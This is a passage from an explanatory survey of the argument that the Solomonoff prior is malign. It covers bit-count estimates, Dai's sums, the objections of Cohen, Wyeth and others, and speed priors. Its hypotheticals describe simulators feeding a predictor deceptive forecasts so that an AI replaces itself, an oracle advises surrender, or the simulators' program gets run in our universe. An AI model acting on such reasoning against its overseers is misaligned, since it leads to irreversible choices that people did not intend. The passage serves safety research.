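1. Pointing to a camera takes many bits. A straightforward hypothesis needs a bridge rule for the camera and an index for one very precise spot in the universe. Christiano thought the full description would be much shorter than anything existing compression software could produce, but long enough to leave room for a shorter rival.

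2. A short program can generate a world where intelligent life arises. Christiano expected that some Turing machines (idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape) with only two to four internal states could do this. Life that appears anywhere in such a world may spread until it controls most of it. The program doesn't need extra bits for any of this history, because the history follows from the laws.

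3. The inhabitants can learn which readouts of their world are simplest. Once they know their laws and starting conditions, they can ask how an outsider would extract a string of bits from their world, and which methods take the fewest bits to specify. In a world that begins with one nonzero cell on a grid, a very simple method is to keep reading that cell.

4. They can write predictions there. They need to control only the few regions that the simplest methods read, and they can use many of those regions at once. For each region, the prior contains a program that runs their world and outputs what they wrote.

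5. They can concentrate on the data streams that people use for important decisions. They don't gain anything by predicting a random string or a camera that nobody consults.

6. They can predict correctly until the moment that matters. Their program keeps its weight as long as its output matches the camera's signal, and at the chosen decision they write a false continuation.

Christiano expected some simulators to keep making accurate predictions forever, but thought most would have their own agendas. Critics later disputed several of these steps, especially the third, and other researchers proposed priors meant to remove the simulators' advantage.

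Xu gave an example of how the inhabitants of a simulated universe can control a program's output. One program in the prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 onward, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could make that program output any message by moving iron around. The program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but a civilization that knew its own physics could look for simpler programs.

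The sixth step also avoids the usual penalty on programs that change their behavior on a certain date. As Xu pointed out, a simulator program doesn't contain the date or the change. Its inhabitants work out when to deceive the agent.

### How many bits the simulators need

The simulators' choices still affect the weight of the hypothesis, because not every civilization would make them. If one civilization in a thousand tries to influence the prior, the programs containing those civilizations have about a thousandth of the combined weight of all programs that produce civilizations, a penalty of $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Christiano considered this significant but not decisive, and suspected that the true proportion was much higher.

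He thought it plausible that simulator hypotheses start with a total weight of more than one in a million, or one in a billion, a handicap of 20 or 30 bits. He called even this an absurdly high number. It depends on the choice of universal machine and leaves out programs that never do anything interesting.

Xu tried to count the bits needed to specify one world in Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid is alive or dead and a simple rule about its neighbors determines its next state. Programmers compete to write this rule as briefly as possible. The shortest version Xu knew of took six bytes, which a friend thought contained about four bytes of real information. Xu allowed eight bytes for a starting pattern that fits in an eight-by-eight square, and about two more bytes for an instruction to read one cell at very long intervals. Even a number as large as $10^{10^{10}}$ has a short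 description, so the intervals could give the inhabitants plenty of time to evolve and study their world between readings.

Xu estimated the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and thought anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes was reasonable. Even the top of that range, 8,000 bits, is half of Hutter's lowest estimate for known physics. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the calculation. Eight bytes can specify any pattern in the square, but Xu gave no example of one that leads to intelligent life. Xu's evidence was that some patterns of 10 cells grow forever and that a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game, but growth and copying are far simpler than a civilization that studies other universes.

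Xu also compared the simulators' 10 to 1,000 bytes with the information in an agent's observations. Xu estimated that the observations would need at least a million bytes to show that someone was using the Solomonoff prior, with a particular universal machine, to make an important decision. Xu concluded that this left the simulators a wide margin. But a million bytes of raw data can have a much shorter description. Hutter's highest estimate for a program containing known physics was 20,000 bytes, and any truly random events in the data would add the same number of bits to both the simulation hypothesis and the straightforward one. The simulation hypothesis therefore has to be shorter than the shortest straightforward description of the data, however long the data are.

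### Dai's two sums

Wei Dai wrote out the comparison in a reply to Wyeth, who quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The agent lives in a universe called Predictoria. In another universe, Adversaria, a civilization has spread through space and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. For simplicity, Dai assumed that both universes have the same laws and no randomness, and that each simulation is something like a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The description lengths are

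$$\text{Real planet:}\quad K(P) + K(\mathrm{ICs}_P \mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}_P \mid \ldots)$$

$$\text{Simulation:}\quad K(P) + K(\mathrm{ICs}_A \mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}_{\mathrm{Sim}} \mid \ldots)$$

Here $P$ stands for the laws, ICs for the starting conditions and Ptr for the pointer to the planet or to its simulated copy. The vertical bar means "given", so $K(\mathrm{ICs}_P \mid P)$ is the number of bits needed to describe Predictoria's starting conditions to a program that already contains the laws. The dots stand for the parts listed earlier in the sum.

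The laws cancel exactly. The starting conditions cancel approximately if both universes begin simply, because Adversaria's civilization, computers and nanobots develop from its starting conditions and need no separate description. The comparison then depends on the two pointers.

If a pointer gives a location, and the two universes are equally large, pointing to one simulation takes about as many bits as pointing to the real planet. The trillion simulations then have a trillion times the planet's weight, which is a lead of 40 bits. Dai added the condition that universes that become like Adversaria must not have much less total weight than universes that become like Predictoria. If they have a thousandth of the weight, the lead falls to 30 bits, or about a billion to one. If the pointer instead picks a simulation from a list, the number of simulations gives no lead, as with copies in UDASSA.

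The reconstructions are physical, so the bridge rule from matter to camera signal is the same in both universes and adds the same amount to both sums. In this version, the simulators gain their advantage by running many copies. Christiano's simulators may instead live under completely different laws and write the camera's signal directly into a convenient place.

If the simulators' laws differ from Predictoria's, $K(P)$ cancels less neatly. The program has to contain the simulators' laws, and the simulators have to choose Predictoria from all the worlds they could simulate. If they weight worlds roughly as the prior does, they are less likely to choose Predictoria the longer its laws are. The length of Predictoria's laws therefore still enters both sums, since it adds to the length of the program in one and lowers the probability of the simulators' choice in the other. Wyeth concluded that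 the question is more or less whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to our planet and the predictor on it.

### A simpler readout

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan the first of two ways simulators could shorten the program. Pixels are very hard to describe in terms of basic physics. Simulators who understand this can compute what the camera would show and record the result in something like the spins of electrons, which are much easier to describe in those terms. The simulators work out the translation from matter to pixels themselves, so the program doesn't have to contain it. This replaces a long bridge rule with a long computation, which the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize.

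Kosoy suggested that this might save 100 bits, which would multiply the relative weight of the simulator hypothesis by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. An agent that began by considering the two hypotheses equally likely would then be practically certain that it was in a simulation. The 100 bits are only an illustration, and if the translation takes 20,000 bits, as supposed earlier, the saving could be far larger.

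A simpler readout can add as much weight to a simulation as running a large number of copies. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* separates the two by first making the argument without the Solomonoff prior. In that version, simulators with a great deal of computing power run millions of low-compute simulations that contain only one AI and its observations, and the AI decides that it is probably in one of them. In the Solomonoff version, a single simulation in an easily described place is enough. If the readout saves 40 bits, one copy has as much weight as about a trillion copies at ordinary locations.

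### Choosing whom to simulate

The second saving comes from the simulators' interest in important decisions. On the straightforward hypothesis, it is arbitrary that the observations come from this camera and not from a milkmaid, a wizard or a clump of water in the sea. Those alternatives appear in a story Kosoy told in a review beneath Xu's post. Seven wizards summon an immensely intelligent being, the Holy One, and ask it to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws better than they do, but it can't explain why it is the Holy One. Then it works out that many simple universes contain civilizations with a reason to simulate exactly its point of view, because it is about to make a momentous choice. It concludes that these civilizations are its true summoners and starts serving them.

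Wyeth attributes this saving to the agent's Cartesian assumptions. The Solomonoff prior contains no information that someone is using it for prediction, so under the prior, the observations might come from inside a star or from a random dust cloud. A straightforward hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Simulators who want to influence decisions look only at inhabited planets and the beings who make decisions there, so their hypothesis needs almost no extra bits for most of that information.

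The simulators can also select agents by the universal machine each one uses. Every machine gives some worlds unusually short descriptions, and simulators have the most influence over agents whose machine does this for the simulators' own world. In a passage quoted in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano described simulators who search for such agents, pick one at random, weighted by its importance and their leverage over it, and write out predictions of what it will observe. Xu guessed that between one world in a million and one in a billion would use a suitable machine. Simulators who ignore all the others can give each remaining world a million to a billion times as much probability, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, ignoring the rest saves 10 more.

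Christiano argued that this selection also helps the simulators as data come in. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the data streams that agents feed into the prior when they make important decisions, weighted by importance. No other distribution gives those streams a higher average log probability, so simulators who sample from something close to $q$ should tend to gain on rival hypotheses. The average covers all important decisions in all the worlds the simulators consider, so it doesn't guarantee a gain in any particular agent's case. The gain also depends on the simulators estimating $q$ well.

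The two savings fit into one inequality. Let $s$ be the number of bits for the simulators' world, its readout and their decision to take part. Let $n$ be the number of equally important data streams they might copy from our world, and let $f$ be the factor they gain by ignoring worlds where they have little leverage. If they otherwise weight worlds as the prior does, the length of our laws cancels, and the simulator hypothesis has the greater weight when

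$$s + \log_2 n - \log_2 f \;<\; L(\text{bridge rule}) + L(\text{index})$$

The bridge rule appears only on the right. The index also appears there, but the simulators need only $\log_2 n$ bits to pick one important stream. With a million streams that is 20 bits, compared with Hutter's 111 bits for one person on one planet. If $f$ is also a million, the two logarithms cancel, and $s$ alone determines the outcome. In the table, $s$ comes from Xu's range, and Christiano's 10 bits are added for the decision to take part.

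| Bits for the simulators ($s$) | If self-location takes 111 bits | If self-location takes 20,111 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (Xu's low figure) | Simulators lead by 21 | Simulators lead by 20,021 |
| 138 (Xu's main estimate) | Real planet leads by 27 | Simulators lead by 19,973 |
| 8,010 (Xu's high figure) | Real planet leads by 7,899 | Simulators lead by 12,101 |

Hutter's 111 bits leave out the bridge rule, so the middle column shows the case where translating physics into pixels takes almost no bits. In that case, the simulators lead only if their own world is extremely simple. The right-hand column adds the assumed 20,000 bits for the translation, and the simulators lead throughout. The length of the bridge rule therefore matters more than the exact size of the simulators' world, at least within Xu's range. A real calculation would need better estimates of both, and a value for $n$ that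 isn't a guess.

The second saving also means that an AI and the people around it can disagree about whether they are in a simulation, even though they have the same evidence about the world. Kosoy described this as observers at different vantage points failing to agree. The simulator hypothesis explains why someone would reproduce the AI's observations, but it gives the simulators no reason to reproduce a farmer's. In the story in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, a farmer makes this point to an AI whose advice has just ruined him. The AI agrees that the argument would be good coming from a real farmer, but it does not believe he exists.

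### How a prediction steers a decision

The simulators gain influence only when their predictions differ from those of the straightforward hypothesis. The next observation may prove the simulators wrong, but by then the agent may have made an irreversible choice.

In Kosoy's example, the simulators want the AI to replace itself with another AI that shares their goals. They predict that something wonderful will happen if it does and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, and the wonderful thing never happens. This refutes the simulator hypothesis, but the AI that could have learned from the mistake no longer exists. Xu considered a similar opportunity, in which people ask the prior which program they should write and run next. The simulators could answer with a program that contains the simulators themselves, and so enter our universe.

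Some predictions are never tested. Filan raised the case of simulators who predict a catastrophe if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. An AI that believes them never departs from it, so it never learns that the prediction was false. Kosoy agreed that this makes the problem worse for reinforcement learning agents, which choose between actions by predicting the results of each. Such an agent observes only the result of the action it takes, so its predictions about the other actions go untested, and the simulators can make them as dire as they like.

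An AI that only forecasts can cause the same trouble if people act on its forecasts. In the story with the farmer, humanity has built an oracle that always predicts as accurately as it can. During a crisis with a neighboring alien civilization, the government asks how likely the president is to approve of the decision ten years later, first if humanity goes to war and then if it gives in to the aliens' demands for territory. Ordinary reasoning strongly favors war, since humanity would almost certainly win and the demands are unjust. But the oracle believes it is in a simulation, and it calculates that the likely simulators have values closer to the aliens'. It expects them to show it an approving president if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war, so it predicts approval for giving in. The government hands over the territory. Nobody can check the prediction about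 giving in for ten years, and the prediction about war is never tested because the war doesn't happen.

Simulators can change the decision of an agent that maximizes expected reward even if they have only a small share of the weight. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1,000, and action A is really 5 points better than action B. If simulator hypotheses have 2 percent of the weight and predict 1,000 points for B and none for A, they add 20 points to B's expected reward. A's real advantage, weighted by the remaining 98 percent, is only 4.9 points, so the agent chooses B.

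A long record of accurate predictions doesn't rule the simulators out either. Each time they interfere and the real world carries on as normal, the agent can discard the simulations in which they interfered. But Dai pointed out that the simulators can shut those simulations down and reuse their computers for new ones that start from the agent's real, undisturbed history. These match everything the agent has seen so far, and they can differ from the real world at the next important decision.

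## 2018 to 2025: objections to the simulator argument and the replies

Christiano's argument depends on simulators who can work out how an outsider would read their world, and who think influencing the outsider is worth the effort. Critics have doubted both assumptions. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten related posts from June 2018 to April 2025. Much of the debate took place in the comments, where Christiano answered several critics.

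### An output that nobody inside can see

In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that simulators cannot know how their actions affect the output of the program they live in. He pictured the program as a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, calculates on work tapes, and writes its predictions on an output tape. The simulators and their world exist on the work tapes. Because the machine never reads the output tape, nothing written there can affect what the simulators observe.

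The instructions for writing output are also independent of the instructions that run the world. Cohen's example is a machine with 10 internal states, one input tape and two work tapes, all holding 0s and 1s. It has 80 possible situations, since each of the 10 states can occur with eight combinations of symbols. In each situation it can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, which gives $3^{80}$ output rules, or about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$. All are equally likely and fit the same physics and history. Picking one takes about 127 bits, more than Hutter's 111 bits for locating a person. Simulators who write a message on a huge monument are assuming that the output rule is related to monuments, and Cohen saw no reason for that assumption.

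Christiano agreed that the simulators never learn the rule and that any particular guess is probably wrong. But almost none of the possible rules print the signal from a camera on Earth either. Most print something else, and the agent's data eliminate them. The relevant comparison is between the rules that print something the simulators control and the rules that print what the camera records.

Suppose one rule in $2^{60}$ prints a signal under the simulators' control, and one in $2^{90}$ prints the camera's. The simulators' chance of guessing right is negligible, yet their rules have about a billion times as much weight as the camera's. If they have to divide their effort among a million data streams, their rules still outweigh the camera's by about a thousand to one.

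Christiano thought the real gap would be large because the simulators are trying to make their bits easy to read. In a world that runs on the Game of Life, a camera's recording is an arbitrary-looking arrangement of cells on a moving hard drive, so a program needs many extra instructions to find and decode it. Simulators can write the same bits in star-sized clumps of matter, in particle collisions at energies that never occur naturally, or in a quadrillion places at once. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule for printing a camera's bits such that Christiano couldn't find a simpler rule for printing bits controlled by an advanced civilization.

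Cohen also argued that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0, so simulators who want the next bit to be a 1 seem unable to favor it. Christiano replied that they would send the agent's whole history followed by the bit they want, perhaps as a stream of photons with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A rule that reads the frequencies the wrong way round also reverses the history, so the agent discards it. Specifying the correct reading takes one bit under both the simulator hypothesis and the camera hypothesis.

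This refutes the claim that control is impossible, and Cohen himself conceded that the simulators aren't completely ignorant. Outputs tend to be simple relative to the world that produces them, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere makes that string slightly more likely to appear in the output. He still expected their control to be very weak. Christiano granted that the camera benefits from existing early in history, when the world contains fewer other things that a rule for picking out unusual structures might select. He thought this advantage was tiny, but neither of them measured it.

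### A program without simulators

Simulators gain part of their advantage by concentrating on the data streams that people use for important decisions. Cohen suggested that a short program could do this directly, by sampling strings from the prior and keeping only those that someone relies on for an important decision. The program has no inhabitants, so nobody inside it can make false predictions on purpose. If it is considerably shorter than the simulators' program, it gets most of the weight and the prior is harmless.

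Christiano had considered a rival of this kind in his original post. The program has to describe the prior, so it must include an interpreter for the universal machine, written in that machine's own language. He expected even a simple interpreter to be much longer than a description of the simplest world in which life evolves. Cohen answered that the simulators also need computers, so their world must be able to support the same kind of computation. He thought that worlds that organize themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that organize themselves into life.

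Cohen eventually estimated a numerical range for each program. He gave a 50 percent chance that his estimate would fall within that range after another hour's thought.

| What the program must specify | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a readout they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
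| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the direct program leads by 66 bits. Christiano disputed several entries. The last two decisions together take 20 bits, so only one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought the first three entries overcounted, because a program could scan many worlds for a signal placed there to influence the prior. Simulators can choose a signal that is easy to find, whereas important decisions are not designed to be found. Cohen accepted that this would save many bits. He tentatively guessed that searching for deliberate signals and searching for important data streams would then come within 8 to 15 bits of each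 other.

A gap of 15 bits means odds of about 33,000 to 1, but a different universal machine could easily reverse it. The direct program also has to define what counts as an important decision. Cohen thought this definition would be fairly short because the idea is easy to explain, but an explanation in English relies on what the listener already knows, and a program would have to include any of that knowledge it uses. The objection remains open. It is the more serious of Cohen's two objections for Christiano, who accepted that simulators would influence only a tiny fraction of predictions if the direct program clearly had more weight.

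### Whether the simulators would bother

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, a LessWrong writer argued that manipulating the prior wouldn't be worth the effort for the simulators. They would have to search through vast numbers of universes for agents who use the prior, and would then share their influence with many other simulators who want different things. Christiano replied that each simulator gains little only if many others are already manipulating the prior, in which case the prior is malign. If few are, each has much to gain, and more should join in until manipulators hold most of the prior's weight.

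This works only if the cost of joining is low. Christiano suggested that a civilization could lower it by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent. The expected cost then falls to a hundredth, and the hypothesis loses only $\log_2 100$, or about 7 bits. Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the benefit in the same proportion as the cost, just as someone who won't pay \$100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1 percent.

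Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the straightforward hypothesis, they have 99.9 percent of the total. Halving their weight leaves them with 99.8 percent. Dividing it by 100 still leaves them with 10 times the weight of the straightforward hypothesis, or 91 percent of the total. Simulators with a large lead therefore lose little influence by randomizing. If they started level with the straightforward hypothesis, dividing their weight by 100 would reduce their share from 50 percent to 1 percent, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes would be about right.

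Cohen also doubted that simulators would go through with the deception. Simulators who believe that someone is running their program should expect that person to stop it as soon as its output is wrong. Anyone who proposed a false prediction would then be proposing to end their world, and nearly everyone else would oppose it. The 5 bits he assigned to this doubt in his table imply that 31 out of 32 civilizations trying to control their output would be doing so to survive.

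In Christiano's version, nobody runs the programs. An agent reasons about what the prior contains, much as a mathematician reasons about a set too large to list. A wrong output doesn't switch anything off, so the simulators have no shutdown to fear, but they are still trying to influence an agent that will never observe them.

### Predicting a predictor that no computer can run

In August 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked on LessWrong how the simulators could carry out their plan, since they live in a computable world and the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. They can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it, so the agents in their simulations must be using some computable substitute. The simulators' actions affect the true prior, but they can't calculate what effects they would like to have on it. They can study the substitute, but their actions may not affect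 it.

A practical substitute would probably give little weight to the simulators' program. Computing the history of a universe takes too long for a predictor that has to produce an answer. Its designers would make it give more weight to fast programs, and a program that contains a civilization simulating other civilizations is extremely slow.

The nesting also causes a timing problem. To see how a predictor will react to their message, the simulators have to simulate a world where the predictor runs the simulators' own program, which contains another copy of the same simulation. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) shows that a computer can in principle simulate the universe that contains it, so this isn't contradictory in itself. But each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the inner copy of the simulators reaches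 the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment is in the real simulators' distant past.

One commenter replied that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess which signs of competence the officials will look for and display them, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, some chess programs choose good moves even though they estimate a move's value by playing out the rest of the game at random, which is a very poor model of the opponent. Simulators might also need only crude models of the deeper levels.

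Nostalgebraist answered with an example from fluid dynamics. Air has very little viscosity, but setting it to zero removes the thin layer of slow air around a wing from the equations, and that layer has a large effect on how the wing behaves. Pretending that simulators can compute the prior might likewise be a small idealization that changes the whole outcome. Each nested predictor is a coarser approximation than the one outside it, and nobody has worked out whether the errors stay small.

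An oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it, like the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, would remove the need for approximation. A commenter on the 2024 question doubted that a message would survive, because if the simulators look up the prediction of their own behavior and then do the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss and the message becomes noise. Another commenter replied that many messages don't lead to this paradox. If only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages are self-consistent, settling on either conveys 99 bits. Both commenters wanted a formal model, but neither had one.

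Another commenter described a message that requires no knowledge of the prior. If our universe ran on a very short program and had a center that a rocket could reach, people could leave a plaque there recommending a television cartoon. Aliens who simulated our universe and looked at its center at some enormous, easily described time would find the recommendation, even if the people who left it had never simulated the aliens.

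The plaque shows why uncomputability by itself doesn't refute Christiano. His simulators need a rough idea of which places are easy to describe and which decisions are worth influencing, and neither requires knowing the exact prior. But to keep their weight, simulators, unlike the plaque, must exactly reproduce a long history of observations, which takes far more knowledge of the other universe.

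Uncomputability weakens the argument's connection to predictors that someone could build. The standard way to approximate the prior is to run the first $N$ programs for $N$ steps each and add up the weights of those that match the data. The result approaches the true prior as $N$ grows, though nobody can tell how close it is at any stage. For any $N$ that humans could feasibly use, the programs that contain civilizations would still be far from producing any output, so they would contribute nothing. The danger is greater for the kind of machine Christiano had in mind, which reasons about the prior in the abstract, as he and his critics do, and adopts whatever it concludes.

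### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, at first rejected the argument. In *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth (2025) complained that people kept making claims about the prior without proving them: "please I am begging you to prove theorems". He pointed out that simulators matter to an agent's predictions only if they are producing its observations, so the argument is a form of the simulation hypothesis. He thought this hypothesis added bits without explaining anything the agent had seen. It also has to predict some departure from ordinary physics, and different simulators would interfere at different times and in different directions. Under Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, after 10,000 days without interference, the chance of interference the next day is about one in 10,000.

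Dai replied with two sums showing that the simulators needn't add many bits. Wyeth partly changed his mind in April 2025, after talking with several researchers at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explained that he had trusted the prior as a correct way to reason. If it gave weight to being in a simulation, he had thought, people should presumably take that possibility seriously too, and there was no attack to worry about.

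He changed his view because the Solomonoff prior leaves out something people know about the agent, which is that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. This omission is why simulators can save bits by looking only for decision makers.

Wyeth compared this to an argument for the existence of God. That argument says you could easily have been a rock, so it is remarkable that you are a thinking being. It suggests that perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, and if so, you should find out what He wants. Wyeth had expected an ideal predictor to dismiss this argument, but he came to think that Solomonoff induction would give it more credit than people might.

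He remained doubtful that the simulators would succeed, and listed what their world would need.

| Requirement | Wyeth's reason or doubt |
|---|---|
| Simple laws | The hypothesis has little weight otherwise |
| Intelligent life that evolves by itself | A program that defines intelligence explicitly could find the real predictor more cheaply |
| Fairly rapid evolution | A very late time may take many bits to specify |
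| Inhabitants who care strongly about other universes | This concern may rest on a philosophical mistake |
| A great deal of computing power | The inhabitants have to run simulations |
| Coordination with rival simulators | Computable worlds can't compute the prior, so rivals may struggle to reason about one another |

The agent's own universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, and the agent must be able to reason at least approximately about the simulators. Wyeth credited the point about late times to Abram Demski. Xu's observation that some enormous numbers have short descriptions partly answers it, because simulators can choose a late time that has a short description. Christiano expected rivals to bargain early in their histories, though he acknowledged that few people share his optimism about this.

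Even a long list of requirements may add only a small penalty in bits. If one candidate world in ten met each of the six requirements, and the requirements were independent, the total penalty would be about 20 bits. That could decide the matter if self-location takes 111 bits, but it would make almost no difference if the bridge rule takes thousands. The list refutes the argument only if some requirement is close to impossible to meet. The hardest to meet are probably that the inhabitants care about other universes and that they can coordinate. Doubts about these two don't depend on the size of the bridge rule.

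Wyeth also argued that the opportunities for deception run out, because only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Fewer than $2^{21}$ moments, or about two million, can be described in at most 20 bits. If each moment is one second, that is about 24 days in all of history. The simulators' program doesn't have to contain the date, but all the simulations that will ever interfere have a finite total weight, and each important moment that passes without interference uses up some of it. Restarting simulations from the agent's undisturbed history, as Dai proposed, doesn't avoid this limit, because each restarted simulation needs its own index.

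An agent that lives long enough will therefore stop expecting simulators to interfere. Wyeth conceded that this could take a very long time, because description lengths grow so slowly, and that until then the fear of interference might still affect decisions, especially the most important ones. He guessed that the prior isn't malign in practice, and he wasn't sure whether the question was relevant to real AI systems.

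### When the belief in a simulation is correct

An agent is right to conclude that it is probably in a simulation if most agents with the same evidence are in one. David Matolcsi, who wrote *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), uses this argument to defend the oracle in his story, which handed over humanity's territory. A reader objected that a superintelligent oracle wouldn't wrongly conclude that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi replied that the conclusion was right, because most of the beings like the oracle in the story are simulated.

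He blames the humans for asking how probable it was that the president would approve, when they should have weighted each possibility by how much depended on it. Suppose there are a million simulations of the crisis and one real crisis. The decision affects a thousand lives in each simulation and a trillion in the real world. The chance of being in the real world is about one in a million, but the real world has 99.9 percent of the lives at stake. People who weight their decisions by the stakes will act almost as if the simulations didn't exist.

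Matolcsi applied the same reasoning to himself. He thought he was likely in a short simulation while writing his post, because simulators might be especially interested in how people think about simulations. He also thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before the simulation ended. He still wouldn't bet \$100 on the message, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end.

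This remedy works for people who consult an oracle about the fate of their civilization, but not for an agent like AIXI, which maximizes its own reward wherever it is. If such an agent believes that simulators control its rewards, the size of the real world gives it no reason to ignore them.

The simpler argument also survives several of the earlier objections. Matolcsi regards questions about computability and life in very simple worlds as distractions, since the simulators could live in a universe like ours and just run more simulations. They also wouldn't need to find an output channel. One critic objected that an agent can't learn what simulators want from being in a simulation, since simulators might want anything. Matolcsi answered that almost all simulators would want the agent to give power to an AI that finds out what simulators want and does it. He accepted that the rest of the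 oracle's reasoning about their values was speculative.

The number of copies justifies the belief that one is simulated only to the extent that the simulators' weight comes from that number. If there is one real agent and one simulated copy, counting agents gives even odds of being the copy. But if specifying the copy's readout takes 100 fewer bits, as in Kosoy's illustration, being the copy becomes practically certain. Someone who accepts UDASSA would accept this certainty, because on that view an observer who is easier to describe has more weight. Anyone who shares Carlsmith's objection to giving equally real people unequal weights should consider it an error.

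### Refusing to be influenced

A commenter on Wyeth's April post suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem. The simulators copy an agent's observations only because they expect to influence it. If the agent would never give in, they gain nothing by simulating it, so it can conclude that it isn't in one of their simulations. The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second, smaller prize. A player who knows they won't take the smaller prize can be confident that the box is full.

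Another commenter replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and it gets that model from its prior. Under a malign hypothesis, the agent might only find that its model predicts disaster after every action except one, without seeing any threat from simulators. It can't dismiss these predictions as manipulation, because that suspicion would be another belief derived from the same prior. The first commenter still thought that the agent's policy should affect which worlds it expects to be in, but couldn't state the idea formally.

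The reply is convincing but limited. Refusing to give in might deter simulators whom the agent has already identified, if they simulate only agents who comply. But the agent has to consult its prior to judge how many simulators are like that and how many would run the simulation anyway. A system that only makes predictions can't use this defense, because it takes no actions and so can't refuse.

The argument also depends on the simulators' decision theory. Christiano acknowledged that his argument fails if no civilization sees a reason to act on the chance that distant agents are reasoning about it. If only a small fraction do, the hypothesis loses some bits. He thought the argument was most robust when the agent simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to manipulating the prior. A commitment made inside such a simulation affects the agent through ordinary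 causation.

In the 2024 discussion, Nostalgebraist suggested that the simulators might all have reason to leave the prior alone. They also live inside a program and have to work out which one, so they would prefer a prior that nobody had manipulated. If they expect others in their position to reason as they do, then by choosing to manipulate the prior they are in effect choosing to be manipulated themselves. A commenter mostly agreed but thought that some worlds might be full of naive agents, whom simulators could exploit without expecting the same treatment in return.

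Such restraint would have to be almost universal. If the simulators would otherwise have 1,000 times the weight of the straightforward hypothesis, 99.9 percent of them, by weight, would have to abstain just to make the odds even. With a lead of 100 bits, all but about one part in $10^{30}$ would have to abstain.

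## 2016 to 2021: priors meant to remove the simulators' advantage

The designer of an AI can choose its prior but can't control distant simulators. A repaired prior must still favor simple laws over complicated ones, because an agent without this preference can't generalize from its data. It must also give more weight to an ordinary agent's bridge rule, or less to the simulators' shortcut, until the true hypothesis is no longer much less probable than the simulators' hypothesis. Researchers tried penalizing hypotheses for running time, having the agent ask a person whenever the leading hypotheses disagree, and giving the bridge rule its own prior.

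### Charging for running time

In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which, unlike the Solomonoff prior, penalizes long computations such as the simulators'. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyzed a variant with a simple formula:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$, so each doubling of the running time adds a penalty of one bit. The strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$.

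An agent with this prior can still learn. Filan and colleagues proved that if a deterministic program generates the observations in polynomial time, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the number of observations. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, the speed prior is computable, but the best method they found for computing it takes doubly exponential time, so it is no more usable in practice.

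A penalty of one bit per doubling of runtime is mild. If the simulators' program runs $10^{100}$ times as long as a direct model of the camera and its surroundings, its extra penalty is only 332 bits. The direct model gets more prior weight only if its description is less than 332 bits longer than the simulators' program. A hypothesis that runs our entire universe to read one camera also has an enormous runtime, so the penalty may hardly change the simulators' advantage over it.

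A larger penalty on computation would exclude simulated civilizations more reliably. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's suggestion that neural networks that never use the same parameter in two places are probably benign, because each step of computation needs its own parameters. A trillion steps would add something like a trillion bits, compared with 40 under the speed prior. But a law of physics applies the same rule everywhere, and such a network would need a separate copy of the rule for each application, so the penalty would also remove most of the advantage of simple laws.

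A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed a strict time limit instead, with equal weight for all programs of some fixed length that finish within it. This prior is computable and keeps a version of Solomonoff's error bound, though only relative to predictors that meet the time limit. The limit could exclude any program that has to run a universe, but not one that reaches the simulators' conclusions by a faster method.

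### Zoo Earths

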